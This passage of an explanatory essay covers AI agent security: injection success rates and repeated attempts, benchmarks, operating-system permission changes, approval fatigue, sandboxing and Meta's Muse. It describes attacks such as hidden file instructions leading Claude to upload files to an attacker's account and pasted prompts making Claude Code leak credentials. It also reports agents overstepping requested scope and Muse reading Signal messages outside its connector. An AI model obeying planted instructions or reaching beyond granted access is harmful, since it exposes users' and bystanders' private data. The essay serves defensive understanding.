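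That is a very good result, but it doesn't prove that the true rate is zero. If 0.27% of such attempts worked, 1,100 independent attempts would still all fail about one time in twenty. Ten attempts in the same environment aren't fully independent, so the uncertainty is even larger. Red-teamers also developed the attacks against Opus 4.7 and didn't revise them for Fable 5.1, and the coding results show how much revising attacks can change the results.

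### Why trying again helps the attacker

Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability p, and one attempt has no effect on the next. The chance that n attempts all fail is (1 − p)ⁿ, so the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

For Opus 4.7, the May figure of p = 0.1% gives 9.5% when n = 100, but the measured rate was 5–6%. Rounding alone could explain the difference, because a true rate of 0.05% would also appear as 0.1%, and gives 4.9% after 100 attempts. At rates this low, the second decimal place matters a great deal, and companies often leave it out.

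The formula assumes that p is constant. An attacker who learns from failures will raise p, so the formula will underestimate the danger. But p also varies between tasks, which makes the formula overestimate the danger. If an attack always works on half of an agent's tasks and never works on the rest, its average success rate is 50% after one attempt and still 50% after a hundred.

CAISI's results show this second effect. Its staff repeated attacks with five different goals 25 times each, and the average success rate rose from 57% to 80%. With p at 57%, the formula gives a success rate above 99.9999% for 25 attempts, so some of the attacks clearly kept failing on the same tasks.

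VentureBeat reports a similar pattern for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. When that model operated a graphical interface without safeguards, 17.8% of single attempts succeeded, and 78.6% of attacks succeeded within 200 attempts. The formula would again predict almost 100%. With safeguards, 57.1% of attacks succeeded within 200 attempts.

A measured rate for repeated attempts is therefore much better than one calculated from a single attempt. The formula still shows why a 0.1% success rate isn't very reassuring. At that rate, an attacker needs 693 attempts for an even chance of success. Sending 693 emails to one person would be slow and conspicuous, but an attacker could email 1,000 people once each, as spammers routinely do, and have a 63% chance that at least one recipient's agent obeys. Anthropic similarly points out that an attacker doesn't need to target anyone in particular.

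An attacker can also open an account with the same agent, test hostile emails there privately until one works, and send only that one to other people. Even the first hostile email a user receives may therefore have been refined through many failed attempts.

Attackers can practise on one model to prepare for attacking another. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* reports that attacks developed against the more resistant models were particularly likely to work on less resistant ones, while the reverse was not true. Companies may notice this practice when it happens on their own servers, but not when the attacker uses a model that runs on the attacker's own computer.

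### Tests on computers, phones and in messaging channels

Many injection tests use coding tasks or simulated shops, but a few come closer to what a personal agent does. In Anthropic's computer-use test, the model controlled a graphical interface in 14 scenarios, and Gray Swan's attacker had 200 attempts at each. Two of the 2,800 attempts against Fable 5.1 succeeded, compared with five against Opus 5, a difference too small to be meaningful. Both models did far better than Opus 4.6 did in February, which probably reflects some real progress, though the attacks may also have changed.

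CAISI's experiment is still useful for mail and messaging because it separated the attackers' goals. These included sending a harmless email to a stranger, passing on a two-factor authentication code, and sending a personalised phishing email to everyone the user was meeting that day. The most ambitious attack tried to steal the user's five largest files, delete the originals and demand a ransom.

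The average success rate of 57% hid large differences between kinds of attack. Attempts to steal large amounts of data had a low success rate, but one success would do far more harm than a hundred attacks that only produced harmless emails. Separate rates for each kind of harm would be more useful than an average to a user deciding what to connect to an agent.

Li and colleagues describe MobileSafetyBench, a 2024 test that runs agents on simulated Android phones. It has 250 tasks involving messages, calendars, social media and money, and 50 scenarios contain planted instructions. The leading agents of the time resisted these instructions poorly.

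A newer test, AgentLAB (2026), has 644 cases in 28 environments and covers attacks that develop over a long job, including ones that plant false information in an agent's memory. Attacks on GPT-5.1 succeeded about 70% of the time on average. These long-running attacks matter for personal agents, which increasingly remember things and work for hours. Dziemian and colleagues' competition couldn't detect this weakness because each attack had to work within a single turn of the conversation.

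Some security tests don't produce a percentage. In *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems*, Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues (2026) examined OpenClaw and three similar agents: IronClaw, Nanobot and NemoClaw. These agents run on a computer the user controls, and people can extend them with add-ons called skills. Pirch and colleagues treated the model as an operating system treats an untrusted user, and checked whether the software around the model enforced any limits.

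Several protections failed even against an attacker with modest abilities. All four agents enforced their file restrictions with the same privileges as the code that handled incoming text, so no firm barrier separated those restrictions from the code exposed to strangers. OpenClaw had accumulated more than 100 publicly catalogued vulnerabilities, five of them critical, since its release in November 2025.

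Flaws of this kind don't depend on how often a model makes mistakes. A better model might refuse more hostile instructions, but it wouldn't fix the file restrictions. Pirch and colleagues think that established operating-system techniques could address many of the vulnerabilities, although some of what these agents do is insecure by design.

### Why the scores don't form one ranking

The agent with the lowest of these percentages isn't necessarily the most secure, because even two versions of one benchmark can give quite different results. The Decoder reported that Opus 5 had an attack success rate of 2.0% after fifteen attempts on an earlier version of Gray Swan's indirect-injection benchmark. In September the figure for the same model was 4.8%, but by then nine scenarios and 670 attacks had been added and the test conditions had changed. The increase therefore doesn't show that Opus 5 became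 less secure.

Comparisons between unrelated tests are even less reliable. Attacks on models in the GPT-5 family succeeded at most 8.5% of the time in the competition, while attacks on GPT-5.1 succeeded about 70% of the time in AgentLAB. The two tests used different models, attackers, attack lengths and definitions of success. In the competition, an attacker usually had to both cause harm and hide it from the user.

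Different safety benchmarks rank models differently. Li and colleagues compared twelve models on four benchmarks and measured the agreement between the rankings with Kendall's W, which is 0 when there is no agreement and 1 when the rankings are identical. W was 0.10. Four random rankings would average 0.25, so the benchmarks agreed no more than they would by chance.

The four benchmarks covered three dangers: users who ask for something harmful, planted instructions, and agents that break rules to reach a goal. A model could easily be good at refusing a criminal user and bad at ignoring instructions planted in an email. The result is therefore strong evidence against using a single safety score for agents, but it doesn't show whether two good tests of prompt injection would give consistent results.

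Comparisons between models are safest when the test version, attacker and defences are the same. Even then, the table of coding results shows that switching to a stronger attacker can reverse the models' ranking.

### What the rates don't say about real attacks

The number of people these attacks harm depends not only on the success rate but also on how many hostile messages agents read and how much private data those agents can reach. If criminals sent one hostile email to each of a million agents and 0.1% of the emails worked, they would take over about 1,000 agents. If they sent only 100 emails at that rate, they would probably take over none.

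Dziemian and colleagues warn that their results don't represent how often attacks happen in the real world. Participants could see the conversation before they wrote the attack and knew which action they had to trigger. A stranger emailing someone would usually have neither advantage. The researchers describe their results as an upper bound on how vulnerable the agents are within a single turn.

That is true of the attackers' access but perhaps not of their skill. The competition was open to people with little experience, and a few skilled participants had a disproportionate effect on the results. A professional might succeed more often than the average participant, even with less information.

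Tests of indirect prompt injection also leave out attacks that go through the user. In a February 2026 exercise, an Anthropic researcher emailed a colleague a ready-made prompt and asked them to run it. The prompt looked like routine work but also told Claude Code to send login credentials to an outside server. Claude did so in 24 of 25 runs. Anthropic's model-level defences rely on what the user wants, and here the user had supplied the instruction. An agent that almost never obeys instructions in a stranger's email may still follow them if the user pastes them in.

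## What are operating systems changing?

Apple is adding finer permissions to macOS so that a user can give an agent some private data without giving it nearly everything. The changes are part of macOS 27.3, which Apple was still testing in early December 2026, so most Mac users don't have them yet. In Windows 11, Microsoft instead gives agents their own accounts. Phones have long kept apps out of each other's data, which limits what an agent can do there.

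### How macOS decides whether an app may open a file

macOS protects private files with a system called Transparency, Consent and Control (TCC). When an app first tries to open a protected folder such as Documents, macOS works out which app is responsible and checks whether the user has already decided about it. If not, macOS shows a prompt. The user's answer appears under Files & Folders in the privacy settings, and if the user allows access, the app can normally use the folder from then on without asking again. Apple has required this consent for Documents, Downloads, the Desktop, iCloud Drive and network drives since macOS 10.15.

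macOS doesn't ask for permission when the user picks a file in an open or save window. Howard Oakley explains in *Gaining access to privacy-protected folders* (The Eclectic Light Company, 2025) that macOS treats the choice as a sign of intent, so asking again would be redundant.

Full Disk Access overrides the protection of individual folders. In *Privacy: protected folders* (2026), Oakley recommends it for apps that need to work with files anywhere on the Mac, such as backup apps and duplicate file finders, provided the user trusts the app and its supplier.

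Michael Tsai, who develops the Mac spam filter SpamSieve, explains in *Unspecified Full Disk Access Screw Tightening* (2026) that an app can't ask for Full Disk Access with an ordinary prompt. The app can open the right page of System Settings and give instructions, but the user has to turn the permission on. Tsai points out that users therefore mostly read the app maker's explanation of what they are granting, which may not be trustworthy, instead of a standard one from Apple.

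macOS 27 had already tightened some of these rules before Apple turned to agents. An app that tried to open data belonging to another developer's app used to trigger a prompt. According to the release notes quoted in *macOS 27 Denies Cross-Team Container Access Without Asking*, macOS now refuses by default, and the user has to allow the access in the settings. A hurried click on a prompt is no longer enough.

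Apple also moved the database that records the user's privacy choices. A Mac researcher quoted in *Golden Gate Application Support Protection*, a post on Tsai's blog, welcomed the move because attackers with Full Disk Access can no longer change those choices. Previously, an attacker who controlled an app with that permission could potentially have given other software access too.

### The settings don't show all of an app's access

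The macOS privacy settings may not show everything an agent can read. In *Privacy: How locations are protected* (2026), Oakley tested macOS 26.4 with Insent, a simple app that opens protected folders in different ways. He found that choosing a folder in a file-open window can override the restriction shown for Desktop, Documents or Downloads. The choice changes what the app's sandbox allows, but TCC does not track that change, so Files & Folders can show that an app has no access to Documents when it can read everything there.

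This access can also last much longer than the user expects. Tsai writes in *Privacy & Security Settings Don’t Show Intent-Based Access* that he had assumed it ended when the app quit. Oakley found that the access continued until he reset all the Mac's privacy permissions with a Terminal command and restarted. Few people would know to do that, and anyone who did would have to grant their other permissions again.

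Suppose someone picks the Documents folder so that an agent can find one tax return. They might later turn off the agent's access in the settings and believe the access has ended. In separate tests, reported in *Privacy: Which folders are protected in Tahoe?* (2026), Oakley found a protected location where consent seemed to last indefinitely because the settings had no control for withdrawing it.

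Oakley ran these tests in April, before macOS 27, and warns that even his simple app didn't always behave consistently. Tsai more often has the opposite problem, in which macOS loses permissions he has granted and prompts him for them again. Both kinds of error make the settings page an unreliable record of what an agent can open. The Eclectic Light Company advises people to check the list of apps with Full Disk Access from time to time. This is worth doing, but the list doesn't show folders that an app can open because the user once chose them.

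### Apple's October announcement

On 2 October 2026 Apple told developers that it would add controls to Full Disk Access. It said some developers were using the permission in ways that exposed files, mail, messages and browsing history "without users' full knowledge and understanding". Apple expected the risks to "grow substantially" as AI agents became more capable and autonomous. It also acknowledged that a communication app with this access could compromise the privacy of the people its user writes to, who have no say in it.

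Apple didn't name a product, but several commentators connected the announcement with the dispute over Muse and Apple Messages. Apple promised that users could grant the permission only through "very explicit user action". Pogorelec (2026) noted in *Apple tightens macOS disk access as AI agents become more powerful* that Apple gave no release date and didn't explain how the controls would work.

Apple had also written that Full Disk Access bypasses its usual controls so that backup apps can work. John Voorhees of the Apple news site MacStories called this "nonsense" in *Apple Announces Plan to Impose New Full Disk Access Controls* (2026). Only a handful of the apps with the permission on his MacBook Pro were backup apps. The others included the launcher Alfred, the file organiser Hazel, Apple's own image editor Pixelmator Pro and a football game from Apple Arcade. Voorhees agreed that agents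 were a real risk, but feared that Apple might reserve the permission for backup apps and break many useful tools.

His list supports the objection, though perhaps not in the way he intended. If an image editor and a football game have access to nearly all of a person's files, many apps probably have more access than they need. Tsai says nearly all of his own apps use Full Disk Access, often because macOS offers no working alternative. SpamSieve needs to read the user's mail but not their messages or browser history, and Tsai would prefer not to ask for access to those. He argues that because so many harmless apps ask for Full Disk Access, a dishonest one can ask for it without seeming unusual.

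John Gruber, who writes the Apple blog Daring Fireball, also worried in *Apple Is Going to Further Tighten the Screws on Full Disk Access* (2026) that having to authorise each action would severely hamper the apps he depends on. But he had some sympathy for Apple. He estimates that there are about 150 million Mac users, most with little technical knowledge. They have learned from their iPhones that agreeing to an app's requests can't expose everything, and they assume the same of Macs.

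Gruber's explanation seems right to me. Full Disk Access, a permission meant for experts, worked tolerably well while mostly experts used it, but agent makers now have a reason to ask everyone for it. Dan Moren of the Apple site Six Colors points out in *Apple is changing Full Disk Access in macOS* (2026) that agent makers can request the whole disk far more easily than they can list each store of data they might need.

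### What the macOS 27.3 beta changes

Apple released the second beta of macOS 27.3 on 16 November. In that version, when a user adds an app to the Full Disk Access list, the default button is now "Choose Folders", which gives the app access to only the protected folders the user selects. The alternative is "Bypass System Protections".

Heer (2026), in *Apple Previews Restrictions to Full Disk Access Coming in MacOS*, reports that a user who picks the bypass must click a separate red "OK" button for each kind of exposure, such as messages, emails, photos, and the possibility that the app will browse the web as the user, "including bank and medical accounts". The button that grants access works only after the user has clicked all of these. Tsai (2026), in *Full Disk Access in macOS 27.3*, adds that the user must then enter a password and confirm once more. A red warning sign stays next to the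 app in the Files & Folders settings.

The beta also splits the Device Control and Data Access permission, which in version 27.2 lets an app both control the Mac and reach its data. One part, Accessibility, is now meant for assistive technology such as screen readers. The other, System & App Protection Override, is for apps that automate tasks by controlling other apps, and users can choose which apps they may control. For example, a user could let a tool control Mail but not Messages, according to the news site 9to5Mac, which Hackett quotes.

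This matters for agents that work by looking at the screen and clicking. Apple warns that if the user allows the full override instead of choosing apps, the app can see every window, including ones in the background, and record every keystroke. An agent that only needed to file some invoices could then see the user's bank password as they typed it.

*Apple splits Mac app permissions fearing overreaching AI agents* (Pogorelec, 2026) also describes an option to make an app ask each time it needs access. A menu bar indicator shows when one app is controlling another through the override. Some early testers complained that they couldn't dismiss it, and one found it especially annoying for apps that already had permission, such as window-management tools. Federico Viticci, also of MacStories, reports that the menu bar also lists the apps with Full Disk Access, and that a Terminal command can apparently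 turn off the automation indicator (*macOS 27.3’s Full Disk Access Changes Are Better Than I Feared*, 2026).

The indicator is useful because an agent can work while its user is doing something else. But it doesn't show what an app is reading, only that the app has control. Tsai complained in October that if an app asked for access to his mail and then went through his backups, he would have no way to know. The controls in the November beta don't solve that problem.

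Permissions that users granted before the update stay in effect. This avoids breaking millions of existing setups, but it leaves out the people whose experience seems to have prompted the change. If someone gave Muse Full Disk Access in September without understanding it, Muse will still have it after they install 27.3. The new warnings appear only for new requests, so that person would have to remove the permission and grant a narrower one to benefit. Apple could have asked existing users once whether they still wanted each app to have full access, and I think that would have been worth the annoyance.

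Developers of backup apps and assistive technology can ask Apple for an entitlement, an approval that keeps the old process for new installations. Apps that Apple already recognises keep the old process for now without an entitlement. Tsai couldn't tell whether the backup entitlement only skips the warnings or some functions will eventually stop working without it.

### Were the changes milder than developers feared?

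Viticci had been afraid that Apple would remove Full Disk Access. After the November beta, he concluded that the new system was better. Experienced users can still give an agent full access by clicking through the warnings, while others can limit it to particular folders. He thinks this might lead more people to use agents, since someone who doesn't fully trust Meta or OpenAI could still try their products. In comments that Tsai quotes, Gruber wrote that the beta had eased his fears too and gave users "more, not less, control over their Macs".

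The worst fears didn't come true, at least in the beta, and the remaining complaints are narrower. Tsai wants a read-only option, because an app that only searches mail shouldn't also be able to delete it. He also found that some legitimate software had become harder to set up. macOS used to add an app to the Full Disk Access list automatically after the app tried to open a protected folder, so the user only had to turn on a switch. In the beta, the user had to find the app on the disk and add it to the list.

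Nick Heer, who writes the technology blog Pixel Envy, thinks the warnings make apps look like malware. He worries that people will take them less seriously if ordinary utilities trigger them too. His example is Unclack, an app that mutes the microphone while the user types. It has to monitor the keyboard constantly, and macOS can't easily distinguish it from software that steals passwords. People who learn to click through a frightening warning to install Unclack may do the same for an agent, which is a form of approval fatigue.

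Viticci writes that Siri, Apple's own assistant, has capabilities comparable to Full Disk Access but doesn't go through the same permission process or appear in the list. Heer expects this to discourage people from trying other assistants, though he doesn't believe that protecting Siri is Apple's motive. There is good reason to treat Siri differently, since Mac users already have to trust Apple with the operating system. But Siri can also share the wrong information or follow an instruction hidden in an email. Users choosing between two agents would be better informed if the settings described what each can access.

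### Private Folders

In the November beta, an app still couldn't tell macOS which folders it needed or find out which ones the user had shared. Tsai wrote that developers had to explain the choice themselves and send users to System Settings to make it. Apple told users to contact the app's developer if they weren't sure which folders to choose.

The third beta of macOS 27.3 seems to fix at least part of this. *Latest macOS 27.3 beta adds a privacy middle ground for AI apps* (Pandey, 4 December 2026) reports that a new feature, Private Folders, lets apps request access to specific sensitive folders instead of Full Disk Access. The request also shows how many emails or messages the app could read, according to *macOS 27.3 Beta 3 Lets You Give Apps Access* (Levytam, 2026).

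Giving a number is a good idea because people tend to think of the one email they want the agent to find, and a prompt that mentions 60,000 emails, say, would remind them of the rest. But the number doesn't show which emails matter. A person may have much more to lose from one letter from a doctor than from 10,000 shop receipts.

Private Folders would be particularly helpful for something like ChatGPT's plugin for Apple Messages, which needs Full Disk Access although its purpose is to work with messages. OpenAI could change the plugin to ask for the messages alone, but Viticci's optimism about the new controls depends on Meta and OpenAI choosing to support them. Agent makers may prefer to keep asking for full access because it lets an agent handle requests that nobody planned for. However, they now have a reason to ask for less, since each extra warning screen will probably drive away some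 users.

An easy prompt may also lead more people to share their mail, because someone who would have given up halfway through the old instructions might click "Allow". The prompt still seems better than Full Disk Access, because people see what they are agreeing to and the agent gets access to much less data.

### Windows gives agents their own accounts

An agent app on a Mac normally runs under its user's account, and macOS restricts what the app may open. In late 2025, Microsoft began testing a different design for Windows 11. Agents that use it run under separate accounts with limited privileges, in a separate desktop session called an agent workspace. The feature was off by default, and only an administrator could turn it on.

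A separate account for the agent lets Windows apply its ordinary file permissions to it, as it would to another person using the same computer. Windows can also distinguish the agent's actions from the user's, which helps if someone later needs to find out which of them deleted a file.

The agent could ask for access to six of the user's personal folders: Desktop, Documents, Downloads, Music, Pictures and Videos. The user could choose to allow access always, have Windows ask every time, or refuse. When Microsoft introduced these choices, each one applied to all six folders, so a user couldn't let an agent sort photos in Pictures without also letting it read tax returns in Documents.

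The Windows design was cruder than the macOS beta in that respect, but safer in another, because the six folders don't normally include the data files of mail and chat programs. An agent confined to those folders would have had no general permission to read a person's stored messages.

The protection applies only to agents that run in the workspace. A conventional Windows program runs under the user's own account and can usually open any file the user can, without a prompt. The choices about the six folders don't restrict an agent distributed this way. macOS, by contrast, applies its folder protections to all apps, whether or not their developers want them.

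### Why agents can do less on a phone

According to Gruber, an iPhone user can agree to everything an app like Muse asks for and it still can't read their email or their encrypted messages in iMessage or WhatsApp, because no permission allows it. Moren also contrasts the iPhone with the Mac, whose openness he says makes possible some kinds of app that can't exist on an iPhone. He likens an agent with Full Disk Access to someone with power of attorney, who can act without the owner's full knowledge until afterwards.

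This iPhone limit doesn't restrict what the agent's maker can access through other services. If the user has connected a Gmail account to Muse, for example, the agent can still read that mail through Google's servers. Encrypted messages are better protected because a messaging service that can't read them can't provide readable copies through a connector.

A phone assistant can act inside another app by using actions that the app's developer has declared in advance. Apple's system for this is App Intents, and Google has a similar one for Android called AppFunctions. For example, the developer of a messaging app might declare an action that sends a message. The assistant supplies the recipient and the text, and the app's own code sends the message.

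An agent can instead read the screen and tap on it. The main attraction of this method is that it works with apps whose developers haven't added support for agents. Apple doesn't let ordinary iPhone apps control other apps this way. Android does, through accessibility services that the user can turn on, and Google has also been developing a way for its Gemini assistant to operate some apps.

Declared actions are easier to control than taps on a screen. The phone can show the user exactly what the agent is about to do, such as send Ana a message containing a particular sentence, and a developer can choose not to offer a risky action at all. A tap on the same spot might open a photo in one app and confirm a payment in another. An agent that reads the screen to find a chat also sees the names and latest messages of people who have nothing to do with the task.

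But a declared action can still expose private information, depending on how narrowly the developer defines it. If the action searches all messages and returns their full text, the assistant may receive more than it would have seen on the screen. An action that returns only the address in Ana's message would keep her door code and her health remarks away from the model, but few developers are likely to write one that specific.

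### What can a permission for Mail but not Messages prevent?

If a user of macOS 27.3 gives an agent access to Mail but not Messages, macOS should block the agent from opening the message archive, even if the agent maker's settings have a bug or the model searches more widely than the user expected. With Full Disk Access, only the agent maker's code enforces that limit, as the dispute over Muse showed.

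It also reduces what an attacker can gain. An instruction hidden in an email can't make the agent send out messages the agent can't read. Malware that takes over the agent's app can't get those messages either, unless it has another way to reach them. This also benefits the user's friends, who never knew the agent existed.

The permission changes very little inside Mail, however. A user who also lets the agent control the Mail app gives it all three parts of Willison's lethal trifecta. Access to the mail folder alone is somewhat safer because the agent can't control Mail, but it can still send data over its own internet connection. Tsai worries less than most people about apps that read his files because he uses a firewall to block most of them from the network. Blocking network access won't work for an agent whose model runs on a company's servers, since the agent has to send text there.

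Mail can also expose accounts that the user never shared with the agent. Many websites send login codes and password-reset links by email. An attacker who controls an agent with access to Mail could ask a shop or a social network to reset the user's password, then have the agent pass on the link. Even a user who thought carefully about withholding their messages may not realise this.

Excluding Messages doesn't keep every message away from the agent, because macOS controls access to a stored copy of the information and people tend to keep more than one copy. If the agent can also record the screen, it may see a notification when a message arrives. A friend may also have sent the same news by email, or the user may have forwarded it.

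The permission also can't control what the agent shares. If Ana had emailed her door code, an agent with legitimate access to Mail could still pass it to a driver. Making access read-only or limiting it to the past month's emails wouldn't prevent that, although both would reduce the damage from other mistakes.

I would still use the finer permission, starting with the smallest folder that makes the agent useful. Someone who mainly wants help with invoices could save them in a separate folder and share only that, which keeps the agent out of the mailbox. This takes a little effort each month but protects against far more than any choice between Mail and Messages.

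## How do agent makers limit what a manipulated agent can do?

An operating system can keep an agent out of the message archive, but it can't control what the agent does with the mail it is allowed to read. Agent makers therefore ask the user to approve risky actions, run the agent on an isolated computer and check what it sends. Researchers have also designed agents in which a stranger's text never reaches the model that decides what to do. *FMF Issue Brief on Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026), from the industry body Frontier Model Forum, describes defences at several layers: the model, the guardrails and architecture around it, the harness and the tools.

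### Asking the user first

The simplest limit is to require the user's approval before the agent acts. At launch, Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, could read files freely but needed permission to change a file, run a command or use the network. Users approved about 93% of the requests. Anthropic found that the more requests people saw, the less closely they looked at each one. This approval fatigue appeared within weeks.

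Most actions a coding agent proposes are harmless, so a 93% approval rate doesn't prove that people were careless. An experiment is better evidence because the researchers know which requests are bad. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) had 80 volunteers judge 12 requests each, half of which broke the user's instructions. Participants who saw an ordinary prompt with a short description of the next action approved 55% of the harmful requests and 91.7% of the legitimate ones.

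Many of the harmful requests looked fine on their own. In one scenario, the user wants an auditor to receive only the totals from invoices. Text planted in a supplier's note makes the agent copy the full invoice rows into a file, and the agent then asks to send that file to the auditor. The user has already approved the auditor as a recipient and the file name is unremarkable, so a user who sees only this step has no reason to refuse.

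Participants who saw more information approved fewer harmful requests. A second group saw the exact details of the action and approved 43.3%. A third group also saw the user's original instructions and a full log of the agent's steps, and approved 32.5%. The last group saw the same facts organized around the action's consequence, with a statement that the attachment came from the raw invoice rows, and approved 24.2%. With only 20 people per group, the improvement over the plain log could be due to chance.

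Volunteers took a median of 33 seconds to decide with the better prompt, which included the consequence statement, and 16 seconds with the ordinary prompt. At 33 seconds each, forty requests a day would take 22 minutes, and few people would keep that up. Real users also see harmful requests much less often than these volunteers did, which probably makes them less watchful.

Users could instead set rules in advance, so that the agent has to ask less often. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested this with 113 people who had no professional background in software. They supervised a simulated agent through a day of email, travel and errands. Seven of its 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages or posting publicly that the user was travelling. The agent took these steps without any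 attacker manipulating it.

Participants who decided on every action separately blocked 59.6% of the unrequested ones. Those who first set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending, sending, deleting and reading private information blocked only about 40%. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, then approved two-thirds of the unrequested actions the agent asked about. Yan's data don't establish why, but people may have assumed that their rules had already dealt with anything dangerous.

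In another group, a model let routine actions through and referred doubtful ones to the user. It referred all seven unrequested actions, but participants still approved 46% of them. Detecting questionable actions is therefore of limited use if users often approve them. All three groups reported feeling in control, so that feeling is a poor guide to how well a system protects people.

### Requests that people can't judge

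Claude Code's typical user is a developer who can read a command and work out what it will delete. Anthropic argues that an office worker using Claude Cowork shouldn't have to do this. Even experts may have trouble, because a short command can run a long script that isn't shown in the prompt.

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems involving agents and files, and found that user review played a part in 105. In 80 of those, the user had let the agent approve its own actions, often to avoid answering hundreds of approval prompts in a session. In 31, the prompt gave the user too little information.

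Approval also has to come before the agent does anything risky. Between mid-2025 and January 2026, outsiders reported three flaws that let Claude Code run code from a project folder before asking whether the user trusted that folder. Anthropic fixed them by making the agent wait for the user's answer.

A manipulated agent may also mislead the person meant to supervise it. In *Are You Sure?*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) gave 303 people realistic tasks, such as choosing a job candidate, to do with an agent that the researchers had compromised. Only 8.6% noticed the deception. Security warnings often made participants trust the agent more, apparently because they took the warnings as a sign of openness. The warnings that worked interrupted the task and were quick to check.

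Anthropic responded to approval fatigue by reducing the number of actions that need approval. It put Claude Code in a sandbox where the agent can change files in its project folder but has no network access by default. Approval prompts fell by 84% because actions that the sandbox made fairly safe no longer needed approval.

Anthropic later added an auto mode to Claude Code. Its classifier blocks about 0.4% of harmless commands but misses about 17% of the actions in which Claude goes further than the user wanted. Anthropic treats auto mode as an extra layer of protection inside the sandbox, not a replacement for it.

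### Claude Cowork's separate computer

Claude Cowork relies more heavily on isolation because Anthropic doesn't expect its users to judge technical requests. It runs code on the user's computer inside a virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own operating system and files. The virtual machine can access the folder the user chooses to share and Claude's settings folder, but nothing else on the user's disk. Cowork can share a folder as read-only, with permission to change files but not delete them, or with permission to change and delete them.

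The user's passwords and other credentials stay in the computer's own keychain, outside the virtual machine, so a manipulated agent doesn't have them to leak. The virtual machine instead receives a temporary token with limited permissions, which Anthropic can revoke without affecting the user's other logins. Egress controls (rules on outgoing traffic) also limit which internet addresses the code can contact.

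At first, the whole Cowork agent ran inside the virtual machine, and nothing outside it could grant an exception. This was very secure, but Cowork stopped working if the machine failed to start. So Anthropic moved the loop that queries the model outside, where Claude can still answer and help fix the problem. The code Claude writes still runs inside. Anthropic says the move made little difference to security, since the limits on files and network traffic still apply to that code.

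Anthropic also moved out local connectors, the programs on the user's computer that link Claude to other software. They are now treated like any other software the user installs, so adding one means trusting it with much more than the shared folder.

A virtual machine protects the rest of the laptop, but it doesn't protect a connected mailbox, because the mail is on Google's or Microsoft's servers and the agent reads it through the connector. Anthropic says that a compromised Claude can reach only the shared folder until the user adds connectors. For someone who mainly wants help with mail and messages, most of the data that needs protection is data the agent reaches through connectors.

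Isolating Claude in a virtual machine has another drawback for employers, because it also blocks their security software. Administrators can collect a log of events afterwards, but they can't monitor activity inside the virtual machine as it happens.

### The approved address that leaked files

Cowork's isolation once let private files out even though it worked as designed. An outside party reported the flaw to Anthropic. The attacker controlled one file in the user's shared folder, and that file contained hidden instructions. Claude followed the instructions, read other files in the folder and uploaded them to the attacker's own Anthropic account.

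The traffic rules allowed the upload because Cowork has to contact Anthropic's servers to work. The rules checked where the data was going but not whose account would receive it. Anthropic fixed the flaw with a filter inside the virtual machine that lets through only requests carrying that session's token, so an upload to someone else's account now fails.

Anthropic concluded that allowing access to an address also allows the use of every function available there. Likewise, a rule that lets a personal agent contact a mail service to read the inbox may also let it send mail to anyone, unless another rule separates the two. A list of trusted companies is therefore weak protection if strangers can have accounts with them, as they can with nearly every large online service.

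The established virtual machine technology held up in this case, but a filter Anthropic had written itself failed. Anthropic now advises other developers to be wary of custom security components.

### Muse's Sentinel

Sentinel, the program that checks Muse's actions, runs on the same virtual machine as the agent but separately from it. According to Meta, nothing Muse does reaches the internet unless Sentinel approves it. SiliconANGLE's *Meta debuts its ‘secure by design’ personal AI agent Muse* (2026) explains that Sentinel first looks for a policy that already authorises the action and asks the user if there isn't one. It can also block the action.

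Axios reports that a user can limit a permission given to Muse to a particular task, service, transaction or period of time. For example, someone could let Muse buy one train ticket and nothing else. For some purchases, Muse pays with a card number that works only once.

Sentinel issues approval requests itself rather than relying on Muse's model to pass them on. This matters because a manipulated model might claim that the user had already agreed, or describe a harmful action in harmless terms. The separation also avoids the weakness that Pirch and colleagues found in the file restrictions of OpenClaw and similar agents. Meta says Muse can't override Sentinel.

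Sentinel can still prompt the user too often or too seldom. Meta's executives told Axios they knew people might approve requests reflexively, so Muse requests approval for sensitive actions but carries out lower-risk tasks that the user has already authorised. The protection then depends heavily on how broad those authorisations are. For example, a general permission to reply to buyers would cover a message containing the seller's home address, unless Sentinel also checked the message's content.

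### What Meta's own employees reported

Muse has behaved less predictably than Meta's description suggests. For *As Meta bets big on Muse AI agent, early safety mishaps surface*, Paul (2026) reviewed more than two dozen internal posts, many by employees reporting problems to the team that builds Muse. Muse was sending one employee regular messages about tides and fishing weather when it also sent him the balances of two bank accounts. He had never discussed banking with it and feared the balances were someone else's. Others got messages about orders they hadn't placed or a childcare request they hadn't made.

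Meta called these isolated incidents. It said that many of the apparent mix-ups were hallucinations, information the model had made up, and that it had already dealt with them. Paul couldn't establish whether the information was real. If Muse invented the bank balances, the employee received a strange and worrying message, but nobody lost any privacy. If the balances were real, the isolation between users' machines had failed, which would be far more serious.

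Another complaint is better supported. Muse reminded an employee to answer her sister's message on Signal, although she said she had never given it access to other apps. Reuters, where Paul works, then tested this with staff from Signal and the AI Now Institute, a non-profit research group. When testers asked Muse to read Signal messages, it did so through its access to notifications on an Android phone, and through the accessibility and screenshot tools on a Mac.

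In both tests, Muse bypassed the Connector tool, where users are supposed to choose which apps it can access. Meta says that Muse can reach other apps only through permissions that people explicitly grant. Even if that is accurate, it could mislead people, because someone who lets an agent see notifications may not realise that these include the text of encrypted messages. A colleague of the Signal user reported that notification access was on by default on Android.

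Jason Aten complained that Muse read an Apple Messages thread without permission. The Mac test makes his complaint somewhat more plausible because it shows that Muse can get message text from a Mac without a connector, but it doesn't show that Muse did so in his case.

These posts concern what Muse read and what it told its own user, and a check on outgoing actions does little about either. None of them shows that Sentinel let a forbidden message go to a stranger. But users depend more on that check when they have less control over what an agent reads.

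### Keeping a stranger's text away from the plan

Approval, isolation and outgoing checks all limit the damage after a model has followed a stranger's instructions. CaMeL, a design that Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2025, is intended to prevent those instructions from determining the agent's actions. It builds on Simon Willison's 2023 proposal to use one model to plan and another to read untrusted text.

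*CaMeLoT* (2026) describes the design clearly. For the request "find the address Ana sent me and tell the driver", the design would work roughly as follows.

1. A planning model sees the user's request and nothing else. It writes a short program: search for Ana's messages, extract an address, look up the driver, send the driver the address.
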